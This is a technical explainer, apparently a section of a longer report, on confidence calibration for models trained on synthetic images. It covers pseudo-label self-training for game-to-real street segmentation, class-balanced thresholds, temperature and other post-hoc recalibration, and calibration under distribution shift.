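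An overconfident false box makes the car stop for nothing and risk being hit from behind. An underconfident true box is worse, because the car ignores a truck that the detector found, classified correctly and placed well.

Moving the threshold can't fix both errors. At 0.10 the car would stop for the truck, but also for every other weak box whose low score is justified. To ignore the shadow, the threshold would have to exceed 0.90, and the car would then drive towards many real pedestrians. Softening all the confidences doesn't help either, because any correction that keeps the boxes in order still ranks the shadow above the truck.

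A low D-ECE wouldn't rule out either error. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 boxes "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.90. If 94% of the 950 ordinary boxes are correct but only 10% of the 50 boxes around shadows are, about 898 of the 1,000 are correct, for a precision of almost 0.90. The detector is then well calibrated for pedestrians on average, even though its false detections of shadows still stop the car.

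## Pseudo-label confidence in synthetic-to-real segmentation

Developers who train a segmentation model on game images often also have unlabeled real photographs. A common solution is to let the model label every pixel of the photographs and then train it on its more confident predictions, called pseudo-labels. Confidence therefore matters during training as well as afterwards, because confident mistakes become training data.

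### Game images, unlabeled streets and the overlap score

*Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau, 2026) uses the standard setup. The labeled training images come from either GTA5 (24,966 video game images) or SYNTHIA (9,400 rendered street scenes). Cityscapes supplies 2,975 real photographs for training, used without labels, and 500 labeled ones for testing.

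The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which applies the overlap ratio used for detector boxes to the pixels of each class. If a photograph has 100 train pixels and the model labels 60 pixels "train", 50 of them correctly, then 110 pixels either show a train or received that label. The score for trains is 50/110, or about 45 on a scale of 100. The mean covers 19 classes for GTA5 and 16 for SYNTHIA. Every class counts equally, so a model that never labels a train pixel correctly loses up to 5.3 points on the GTA5 test, however few train pixels there are.

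*Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) lists a score of 37.1 for an older network trained on GTA5 without adaptation. The network's score for trains was 0.1.

### Self-training step by step

Modern self-training keeps two copies of the network, a teacher and a student, and repeats four steps:

1. The teacher predicts the class of every pixel in an unlabeled real photograph.
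2. Pixels whose confidence exceeds a threshold keep the predicted class as a pseudo-label. Cheon and colleagues use a threshold of 0.968.
3. The student trains on labeled game images and on the pseudo-labeled photograph, often after pieces of a game image have been pasted into it.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

If $\theta$ stands for a network's weights, the last step is

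$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, the value Cheon and colleagues use, the teacher averages out the student's short-term fluctuations but doesn't stay independent of the student for long. Its earlier weights count for 37% of the average after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500.

An older, simpler version of self-training trains a model on game images, freezes it, uses it to label all the photographs once, and trains a new model on both sets of images. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025) compared this version with modern self-training using the same large network. Training on GTA5 alone gave an mIoU of 71.8, labeling the photographs once gave 73.6, and modern self-training gave 79.8.

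### How overconfidence turns mistakes into labels

The threshold is meant to keep wrong labels out, but it works only as well as the teacher's calibration. The table compares two hypothetical teachers, one calibrated and one overconfident, that label 1,000 real pixels with the same confidences.

| Confidence | Pixels | Wrong labels, calibrated teacher | Wrong labels, overconfident teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
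| 0.99 | 600 | 6 | 60 |
| 0.90 | 250 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.60 | 150 | 60 | 90 |

The confidence threshold determines both the coverage (the share of pixels that receive a label) and the share of those labels that are wrong.

| Threshold | Coverage | Label errors, calibrated | Label errors, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.968 | 60% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.85 | 85% | 3.6% | 15.9% |
| None | 100% | 9.1% | 22.5% |

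Both teachers have the same coverage. A developer without real labels can measure coverage but not label errors, and so cannot tell the two cases apart during training.

The student then learns the 60 wrong labels as if they were true. It becomes more confident on similar pixels, as does the teacher, and pixels that had scored 0.90 may pass the threshold with the same wrong class. Researchers call this confirmation bias. *Adaptive Semantic Segmentation with a Strategic Curriculum of Proxy Labels* (2018) reports this effect in simple self-training from GTA5 to Cityscapes. *Calibrated Adaptive Teacher for Domain Adaptive Intelligent Fault Diagnosis* (2023), which studies machine faults rather than images, also attributes accumulating errors to poor calibration on the new data.

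Even a calibrated teacher can make its student overconfident. Suppose 60% of the pixels of a certain gray surface are road and 40% are sidewalk. Human labels would reflect this split, but the teacher always picks the likelier class, so it labels these pixels "road" whenever it labels them at all. A high confidence threshold excludes most of these ambiguous pixels, which has the same drawback as filtering out ambiguous generated images.

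### Frequent and rare classes

A single confidence threshold for all classes keeps a larger share of the labels for common classes, because the teacher is usually more confident on them. Suppose the teacher labels 90,000 pixels "road" and 1,000 "train", and that 80% of the road pixels but only 5% of the train pixels pass the threshold. The student then gets 72,000 road labels and 50 train labels, which raises the ratio from 90:1 to 1,440:1. After more rounds, the student may stop predicting trains at all.

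Zou et al. (2018), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation via Class-Balanced Self-Training*, set a separate threshold for each class to prevent this. Their method, CBST, selects the most confident pixels within each predicted class. If it selected 40% of the pixels in each class, the student in the example would get 36,000 road labels and 400 train labels, keeping the ratio at 90 to 1.

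The effect appears in the SYNTHIA scores that *Contrastive Learning and Self-Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (2021) collects. CBST scored 22.8 on traffic lights and 29.5 on signs, against 5.4 and 8.1 for ADVENT, a method from the same period that trains the network to make its predictions on real and synthetic images look alike. CBST scored lower than ADVENT on roads (68.0 against 85.6).

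Balanced thresholds don't make the labels more accurate. To collect enough pixels for the train class, the method must accept lower-confidence labels. If most pixels the teacher labels "train" are really buses, this adds wrong labels faster. Later methods also change how the network uses the training images. DAFormer (2022), for example, shows the network rare classes more often. It scored 65.1 on trains, while three methods from 2018 and 2019 listed in *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* scored between 1.7 and 3.9.

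### Softened labels

Zou, Yu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Confidence Regularized Self-Training* that self-training can make a model overconfident in wrong classes and spread the errors. To reduce this overconfidence, their method, CRST, either replaces ordinary (hard) labels with graded (soft) ones or penalizes overly certain predictions.

*Instance Adaptive Self-Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses the best-performing CRST penalty on pseudo-labeled pixels. With $C$ classes and a penalty of strength $\alpha$ (a different quantity from the teacher's $\alpha$), the loss on a pixel with pseudo-label $\hat y$ is

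$$-\log p_{\hat y} - \frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c$$

The second term grows whenever any class gets a probability close to zero. The total is smallest at

$$p_{\hat y} = \frac{1+\alpha/C}{1+\alpha}$$

With 19 classes and an illustrative penalty strength of 0.1, the ideal confidence is 0.91 instead of 1. The penalty therefore limits the student's confidence in wrong labels, but it limits confidence in right ones equally. A teacher trained this way would rarely exceed a fixed confidence threshold of 0.968, so the penalty suits methods like CBST that select pixels by rank.

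The 2020 method instead rewards sharper predictions on the pixels it leaves unlabeled. This raises the model's confidence on the pixels it was least sure about. The effect on calibration is untested.

### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

A network can be highly confident in a wrong label, so some methods compare two outputs. The 2018 *Strategic Curriculum* method gives the network two decoders, the parts that turn internal features into a label map, and drops every pixel on which they disagree. *Rectifying Pseudo Label Learning via Uncertainty Estimation for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (2020) uses a graded version of this comparison. It estimates the variance of each prediction and includes it in the training loss, which in effect sets a different confidence threshold for each pixel.

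*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) instead trains a separate model to estimate how trustworthy each prediction is. On example photographs from Cityscapes, this method kept about as many correct pixels as ordinary confidence did, but fewer wrong ones. The adapted network scored 49.9, compared with 48.6 for the best earlier self-training method in the paper's comparison.

Disagreement helps only when the classifiers make different mistakes. Two decoders trained on the same game images may both label a real tram as a bus. Even combining models trained on different images doesn't always improve the pseudo-labels. In *Unsupervised Collaborative Domain Adaptation for Driving Scene Parsing* (2026), three models trained on different synthetic datasets gave pseudo-labels that scored 37.2, 51.4 and 43.4 on Cityscapes. A majority vote scored 49.9, less than the best single model.

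### Weighting by confident pixels, and masking

Discarding uncertain pixels has a cost of its own. *Two-phase Pseudo Label Densification for Self-training based Domain Adaptation* (2020) objects that it leaves sparse labels, which limit what the network can learn. DAFormer's answer is to keep a label on every pixel and to reduce the weight of the whole photograph when the teacher is unsure. The weight is the share of pixels above the threshold:

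$$q = \frac{\text{pixels with confidence above } \tau}{\text{all pixels}}$$

In the example with 1,000 pixels, $q$ is 0.6 for both teachers, so every pixel's loss is multiplied by 0.6, including the 150 pixels with a confidence of only 0.60. Both teachers' labels get the same weight, although the overconfident teacher's are wrong for 22.5% of the pixels and the calibrated teacher's for 9.1%. As the student becomes more confident, $q$ also rises, whether or not the labels have improved.

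MIC (2023) hides patches of the real photograph from the student and trains it to reproduce the labels that the teacher gave the complete photograph. The student has to infer a hidden piece of sidewalk, for example, from the road and buildings around it. This improves its use of context but does not correct the teacher's wrong labels, and MIC uses the same weight $q$.

### Scores from 2019 to 2026

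Cheon and colleagues collected the published scores. The table shows mIoU on Cityscapes and, for GTA5, the score on trains.

| Method | Year | GTA5 | GTA5, trains only | SYNTHIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVENT | 2019 | 45.5 | 1.7 | 41.2 |
| DACS | 2021 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 48.3 |
| ProDA | 2021 | 57.5 | 1.0 | 55.5 |
| DAFormer | 2022 | 68.3 | 65.1 | 60.9 |
| HRDA | 2022 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 65.8 |
| MIC | 2023 | 75.9 | 80.4 | 67.3 |
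| Cheon and colleagues | 2026 | 77.4 | 83.4 | 68.8 |

Better pseudo-labels explain only part of this progress. DAFormer also introduced a newer, transformer-based network. Cheon and colleagues found that DAFormer's training method scored 57.6 on the older network and 66.7 on the new one. MIC's method scored 63.5 on the older network and 75.2 on the new one. The train class alone accounts for 3.4 of the 16.2 points between DACS and DAFormer.

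Some classes still score poorly. The best method in the table scores 60.4 on fences after training on GTA5 but 10.3 after training on SYNTHIA.

### Vision foundation models

Since 2024, many methods have started from vision foundation models, large networks such as DINOv2 that were trained on huge general collections of real images. In *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Englert, Piva and colleagues (2024) found that, at equal network size, starting from such a model raised mIoU by 1.2 points on the target photographs and by 6.1 points on data outside the target set. *Rein++* (2025) freezes the foundation model and adapts only the decoder and a small added module, again with a slowly updated teacher.

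The 2025 comparison by Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman asks how much self-training still adds. All its networks use DINOv2.

| Labeled synthetic images | No adaptation | Self-training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 8.0 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA and SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | 4.9 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | 1.8 |

A model trained on all the labels in Cityscapes scores about 85. Self-training adds little when the synthetic images are varied and well chosen, but it protects against a poor choice. Replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes lowered the unadapted model's score by 3.8 points and the self-trained model's by only 0.7. Adding more unlabeled photographs made almost no difference.

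Cheon and colleagues use two foundation models to improve the pseudo-labels. SAM, which outlines objects without naming them, divides each photograph into regions. Within each region, the method uses only pixels where the teacher's top probability exceeds 0.968 and leads the next by more than 0.99, though the second condition already guarantees the first. If all these pixels have the same class, the whole region gets that label. DINOv3 provides a typical feature pattern for each class, which the student learns to match. Together, the two models raised MIC's score from 75.2 to 77.4.

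This recovers many pixels that a threshold would discard, but it also gives the most confident pixels more influence. If the only pixels above the threshold on a tram are a few in the windows labeled "bus", the whole tram is labeled "bus". Neither Cheon and colleagues nor the 2025 comparison measured calibration, so it is unknown whether foundation models have made the teacher's confidence more reliable.

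### Whether better overlap came with better confidence

In *DA-Cal*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of adapted models directly. The table shows ECE on Cityscapes for the same kind of network trained on synthetic images only, adapted by self-training, or trained on labeled Cityscapes photographs.

| Synthetic images | Method | mIoU after self-training | ECE, synthetic only | ECE after self-training | ECE, real labels |
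|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | DACS | 51.9 | 0.294 | 0.229 | 0.093 |
| GTA5 | DAFormer | 68.3 | 0.210 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| GTA5 | MIC | 75.5 | 0.181 | 0.104 | 0.059 |
| SYNTHIA | DACS | 47.9 | 0.364 | 0.273 | 0.093 |
| SYNTHIA | DAFormer | 60.9 | 0.271 | 0.187 | 0.063 |
| SYNTHIA | MIC | 67.1 | 0.236 | 0.167 | 0.059 |

Higher overlap came with lower ECE. Self-training lowered ECE in all six cases, and the methods rank in the same order on both measures. Part of the difference between methods comes from the network, since DACS uses an older one that was already the worst calibrated before adaptation. Calibration was still much worse than with real labels. MIC's ECE was 1.8 times as high as with real labels after training on GTA5, and 2.8 times as high after SYNTHIA.

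These values aren't comparable with ECE reported elsewhere. Li and colleagues compute ECE for each class and then average, so that road pixels don't dominate. They don't specify whether a pixel counts towards its true class or its predicted one, which affects the result. If a gray surface is road 60% of the time and sidewalk otherwise, a calibrated model predicts road with confidence 0.6 for all of its pixels. Grouped by true class, the sidewalk pixels would all be wrong at a confidence of 0.6, and the model would appear badly calibrated.

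Overlap and calibration can also move in opposite directions. Li and colleagues trained DAFormer on GTA5 with different kinds of pseudo-label:

| Pseudo-labels | mIoU | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 68.3 | 0.126 |
| Soft | 61.3 | 0.086 |
| Soft, recalibrated during training | 67.5 | 0.068 |
| Hard and soft | 68.6 | 0.105 |
| Hard and recalibrated soft | 69.4 | 0.058 |

Soft labels alone lowered ECE by about a third but also lowered mIoU by 7 points. In image classification, *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) found soft labels better than hard ones, but its method also included a penalty that concentrated each soft label on one class.

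Li and colleagues take the 7-point loss in overlap as evidence that the teacher is miscalibrated, arguing that hard and soft labels from a perfectly calibrated teacher would be equivalent on average. That is true of hard labels drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities, but self-training always uses the top class. Even with a perfectly calibrated teacher, soft labels would teach a confidence of 0.6 on the gray surface, while hard labels would teach a confidence of 1. The measured ECE is better evidence of miscalibration than the loss in overlap.

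DA-Cal adds a small network that assigns each pixel its own temperature. During training, a copy of the segmentation network takes one training step on the recalibrated soft labels, and DA-Cal then adjusts the temperatures to lower the copy's loss on images that combine game scenes and real photographs. This requires no labels for the real photographs. For MIC trained on GTA5, DA-Cal lowered ECE from 0.104 to 0.046 and raised mIoU from 75.5 to 76.3. It lengthened DAFormer's training by 39%. A simpler method, averaging three separately trained MIC networks, lowered ECE to 0.065. So far these are the developers' own measurements, and one side table gives DAFormer the ECE listed elsewhere for DACS, probably a copying error.

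Counting high-confidence errors would show more directly how many wrong pseudo-labels pass the threshold. *Vision-Language-Guided Pseudo-Labels for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation for Waste Sorting* (2026), which also includes a GTA5-to-Cityscapes test, publishes the frequency of these errors with its code, along with the precision, recall and coverage of its pseudo-labels.

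Models do even worse in bad weather. Li and colleagues also adapted models from labeled Cityscapes photographs to ACDC, a set of real street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. After self-training, MIC's ECE was 0.189 on ACDC, compared with 0.104 on Cityscapes after learning from game images. *Unsupervised Collaborative Domain Adaptation* gives an mIoU of 27.6 on ACDC for a model trained on GTA5, compared with 38.7 on Cityscapes, but no calibration figure.

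## Recalibrating with a small set of real images

Self-training needs no labels for the real photographs, but it retrains the whole network. A developer who has a few hundred labeled photographs can instead leave the network unchanged and fit a small correction to its output scores. These corrections differ mainly in how many parameters the developer must estimate.

### Temperature, vector and isotonic scaling

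Temperature scaling divides every class score $z_k$ by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 softens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.84 at $T = 1$ and 0.63 at $T = 2$. The predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

To choose $T$, the developer runs the network once on $n$ held-out labeled images, stores the scores and finds the temperature with the lowest negative log-likelihood:

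$$T^* = \arg\min_T \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_{y_i}(x_i; T)$$

Here $y_i$ is the true class of image $x_i$. Raising $T$ reduces the loss on confident mistakes and increases it on correct predictions, and the total loss is lowest where these two effects balance. Guo and colleagues found this minimum in about ten steps of a standard solver, which takes a fraction of a second.

Vector scaling multiplies each class's score by a factor specific to that class and adds a class-specific constant, called a bias. It can therefore lower the scores of a class that the network predicts too often, which may change predictions. Matrix scaling computes each new score from all the old ones. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that each of these methods amounts to adding one linear layer to the frozen network.

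Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Suppose a network is right on 50%, 70%, 60% and 80% of its images at confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with equally many images at each level. The two middle accuracies are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and maps the four confidences to 0.5, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.8.

| Method | Numbers to estimate | With 4 classes | With 100 classes | With 1,000 classes |
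|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One in total | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | A factor and a bias per class | 8 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | A factor per pair of classes and a bias per class | 20 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |
| Isotonic regression | The steps of a rising curve | Depends on the data | Depends on the data | Depends on the data |

Guo and colleagues fitted one isotonic curve per class and then rescaled the results to add up to 1, which can also change predictions. The next table gives some of their expected calibration errors (ECE). All the images were real.

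| Network and dataset | Images used for fitting | No correction | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.255 | 0.050 |
| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 2,897 | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.211 | 0.052 |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 25,000 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.022 | Failed | 0.052 |

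Every method worked with ten classes, but with a hundred or more, matrix scaling overfitted the small fitting set and made calibration worse. Vector scaling learned nearly the same factor for every class, so it had no advantage over a single temperature.

That last result may not hold for models trained on generated images, because the training and test images in these experiments came from the same dataset. A generator can get one class wrong and another right, as with the butterflies labeled "papillon", and a single temperature can't correct the two classes differently.

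### What a temperature can repair

In the example of two bell curves, the classifier learns a logit of $8x$ instead of $2x$, so dividing the logit by a temperature of 4 corrects its confidence exactly.

Now suppose that the generator also shifts both classes by 0.5, for example because its pictures are brighter than photographs. Generated images of A center on 1.5 and those of B on −0.5. The classifier learns the logit $8x - 4$, and temperature scaling turns it into

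$$\frac{8x - 4}{T}$$

At $x = 0.5$ this is zero for every $T$, so the classifier gives A a probability of 0.5 there, but the correct probability is 0.73. The boundary between the classes is also in the wrong place, which lowers accuracy on real images from 84.1% to 81.2%. The temperature that fits the real images best is about 5. The table shows the error that remains at that temperature.

| Prediction | Share of real images | Accuracy | Average confidence at $T = 5$ |
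|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 91% | 77% |
| B | 62% | 75% | 84% |

After the correction, the classifier is underconfident when it predicts A and overconfident when it predicts B. These errors cancel within each confidence bin, so the overall ECE is only about 0.003, down from 0.146 before the correction. A developer who checks only the overall ECE would miss the problem, but measuring calibration separately for each predicted class would reveal it.

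Vector scaling can fix this case. Dividing the logit by 4 and adding 1 gives $2x$, which corrects the confidence and moves the boundary back to zero.

Neither method can make up for kinds of image that the generator never produced. In the version of the example where the generator leaves out one kind of A, a temperature of 4 lowers the classifier's probability for B at $x = -1.5$ from 0.99999 to 0.95, but the correct value is 0.86.

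### Why the fitting images must be real

Guo and colleagues assume that the images used for fitting come from the same distribution as the test images. Generated validation images break this assumption. The bell-curve classifier is perfectly calibrated on generated images, so fitting a temperature on them gives $T = 1$ and leaves its ECE on real images at 0.117.

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures is a more extreme case. It is about 98% accurate on new pictures from that generator and 10% accurate on photographs. Its confidence is unpublished, but suppose it averages 0.97 on both. Confidence and accuracy would then differ by one point on generated images, so any recalibration method fitted on them would change almost nothing. On photographs, the ECE would be at least 0.87.

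Lowering the model's confidence from 0.97 to 0.10 takes a temperature of about 2.8 if the model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other 199 classes. That temperature would make the model very underconfident on generated images, so a developer who validates on those would reject it, even though it is the right correction for real images.

Real images from the wrong source can mislead too, as Kuzucu and colleagues found for object detectors.

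### How many real images are needed

The accuracy of a group of predictions is itself an estimate. If a model is right on 80% of 50 images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

The true accuracy could easily be anywhere between 0.69 and 0.91, so fifty images are too few to tell whether a confidence of 0.85 is right for that group.

Temperature scaling needs fewer images than this suggests, because every image helps estimate the same number. The next table applies the usual large-sample approximation to the bell-curve classifier, which has a correct temperature of 4 and an uncorrected ECE of 0.117. The figures for 50 images are rough.

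| Real images | Standard error of an accuracy near 0.8 | Standard error of the fitted temperature | Typical ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.057 | 1.1 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 0.028 | 0.55 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.35 | 0.010 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.003 |

Recalibrating on fifty labeled photographs removes about three quarters of the calibration error, and using more than a few hundred brings only small further gains. This is a favorable case, because a single temperature can fully correct the classifier's calibration.

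Methods that correct each class separately need far more real images. With 100 classes, 500 images provide only five per class, so an accuracy of 0.8 measured on one class has a standard error of 0.18. Collecting 50 per class takes 5,000 images for 100 classes and 50,000 for 1,000 classes, the size of ImageNet's validation set. A compromise is to fit a separate correction only for the few classes that matter most, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

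The developer also needs real images to check the result. Testing on the images used for fitting would make the calibration look better than it is, and a small test set inflates the ECE. One remedy is to split the 500 images into five parts, fit the temperature on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once.

Edge cases are hard to cover at any of these sizes. If one photograph in 1,000 shows an overturned vehicle, a random set of 500 has a 39% chance of containing at least one, and the fitted temperature will reflect ordinary traffic.

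### Small validation sets in practice

Hekler and colleagues compared four corrections on ImageNet and on four sets of medical images, ranging from 780 breast ultrasounds to 109,309 retinal scans. The corrections were temperature scaling, an extension of it, an isotonic regression that preserves accuracy, and spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) describes the extension as a weighted average of the predictions at a fitted temperature, a temperature of 1 and an infinite temperature.

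On ImageNet, with 5,000 photographs for fitting, the two flexible methods did best. On the medical images, the two temperature methods were the most reliable. This fits the argument about sample size, but sample size can't be the whole explanation, because the largest medical set has more than twice as many images as the ImageNet validation set. All four methods also helped less on three of the medical sets than on ImageNet.

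Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, trained classifiers on only 2,000 or 5,000 real images. They left out temperature scaling because, they argue, such small datasets can't spare a validation split large enough to fit its parameter. Instead, they changed the training loss, dividing the model's score for an image's class by the sum of its scores for that class over the whole training batch, so that a model gains nothing by raising its confidence on every image. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 images, this lowered a ResNet-50's ECE from 0.283 to 0.223.

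The argument is stronger against vector scaling than against temperature scaling. Ordinary training on CIFAR-100 reached 31% accuracy with 2,000 images and 50% with 5,000. Interpolating between these suggests that holding back 200 of the 2,000 images would lower accuracy by about two points. An ECE of 0.223 is still very high, and 200 images would probably be enough to fit a single temperature that removes most of it. But Zhan and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so the estimate is untested.

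Luo and colleagues report the closest measurement for a model trained on generated images. They trained a CIFAR-100 classifier on real photographs and generated images with ordinary labels, and a temperature of 1.5 lowered its ECE from 0.108 to 0.025. Without any generated images, the best temperature was 1.6, so adding them barely changed the overconfidence, and temperature scaling corrected it about equally well in both cases. However, the generator had learned from the same kind of small pictures, so the gap between generated and real images was probably much smaller than for Stable Diffusion and ImageNet.

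### When the deployed images shift again

A temperature fitted on the photographs available now can be wrong when the camera is later used in fog, in snow or on another country's roads. In the bell-curve example, if fog moves the means of the real classes from ±1 to ±0.5, the correct logit becomes $x$, but a temperature of 4 still gives $2x$. The classifier is overconfident again, though much less so than without the correction, and the right temperature would be 8.

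Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured this effect on ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They used clean photographs both to train the ResNet-50s and to fit the temperature. The table gives the ECE on the corrupted photographs.

| | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
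| Best quarter of the corrupted versions, upper limit | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Worst quarter, lower limit | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped, but less as the corruption became more severe. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, degraded much less, and five networks gave most of the benefit. On a dataset of advertising clicks, temperature scaling made calibration worse.

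A developer without real labels can still use an ensemble, but networks trained on the same generated images will share the generator's mistakes. In the bell-curve example, every network would learn the logit $8x$, so their average would be as overconfident as any one of them.

Recalibrating newer networks on clean photographs can worsen their calibration on other images. Hekler and colleagues fitted the corrections on clean ImageNet photographs and tested six networks, some pretrained on much larger image collections, on corrupted photographs, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. For EVA, one of the newest, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. For ConvNeXt, the corrections improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. For the older ResNet and vision transformer, they improved it on both sets.

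The direction of the original error explains the difference. EVA and ConvNeXt are underconfident on clean photographs, so their fitted temperature is below 1 and sharpens their predictions. The shift then makes the sharpened models overconfident. A model that is overconfident from the start, as classifiers trained on generated images probably are, gets a temperature above 1, which softens its predictions and is safer under a further shift. Developers should therefore check whether their fitted temperature is below 1, because a later shift is then more likely to make the correction harmful.

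### Correcting without labels on the real images

Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, fit a temperature with labeled training-type images and unlabeled target images. Their method, TransCal, gives each labeled image $x$ a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Here $q(x)$ and $p(x)$ are the densities of the target and labeled images at $x$, so labeled images that look like the target images count more. TransCal estimates the weights by training a second classifier to tell target images from labeled ones. If this classifier gives a labeled image a 75% chance of being a target image, the image's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. TransCal then chooses the temperature that minimizes the weighted calibration error.

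The method assumes that a given image has the same label probabilities in the generated and real collections. Generated images that are too typical violate this assumption. In the bell-curve example, the classifier already gives the correct label probabilities for the generated images at every point, so every choice of weights produces a temperature of 1.

The weights are also hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the estimated weights that grows with $(M+1)^4$, where $M$ is the largest weight. At $M = 9$ the factor is 10,000. Networks can tell photographs from generated images almost perfectly, so nearly every generated image would get a weight close to zero and the result would depend on a handful of images.

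*PseudoCal* (2023) uses the unlabeled target images to build an artificial labeled set, then fits an ordinary temperature on it. The artificial set is meant to have the same relationship between confidence and accuracy as the real target images. The method doesn't need the labeled training images or the assumption about label probabilities. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on several kinds of adaptation, including segmentation. Success depends on how well the artificial set imitates the model's real mistakes, which is difficult to check without labels, though even 50 labeled photographs would provide a rough check.

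Wang and colleagues found that classifiers adapted to unlabeled target images were more accurate than unadapted ones but worse calibrated.

### Recalibrating or retraining with the same images

A developer with 100,000 generated images and 500 labeled real ones can use the real images to fit a temperature or add them to the training set. None of the studies discussed here tests both uses of the same images, so she has to choose by reasoning, without a direct comparison.

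In the bell-curve example, the formula for mixed training sets gives an ECE of about 0.116 if the 500 real images are shuffled in with the generated ones, barely below the original 0.117. Drawing real and generated images equally often lowers the ECE to about 0.06 but makes the network more likely to memorize the 500 real images. Fitting a temperature on those 500 images lowers the ECE to about 0.01. Recalibration works best here because only the classifier's confidence is wrong.

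By contrast, a perfect temperature would bring the Qwen-trained classifier's confidence to about 0.10 but leave it wrong on nine photographs in ten. Training on real images can raise its accuracy. In Wachter and colleagues' replacement experiments, the first 10% of real images brought the largest gains.

Most models will fall between these two cases, and the developer can divide the images. She might train on 400 and keep 100 for the temperature, which should be enough for a rough correction, according to the table above. She has to fit the temperature after training, because training changes the scores. She also can't fit it on the 400 training images, since a network is usually more confident and more accurate on images it has learned from.

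If training takes little compute, for example because she retrains only the final layer, she can use all 500 real images for both training and calibration. She trains five versions, leaving a different fifth of the real images out of each, and records each version's scores on the fifth it wasn't trained on. She then fits one temperature to the scores for all 500 images and applies it to a final version trained on all the data. Because that version is trained on slightly more real data than the other five, the temperature may be a little too high for it.
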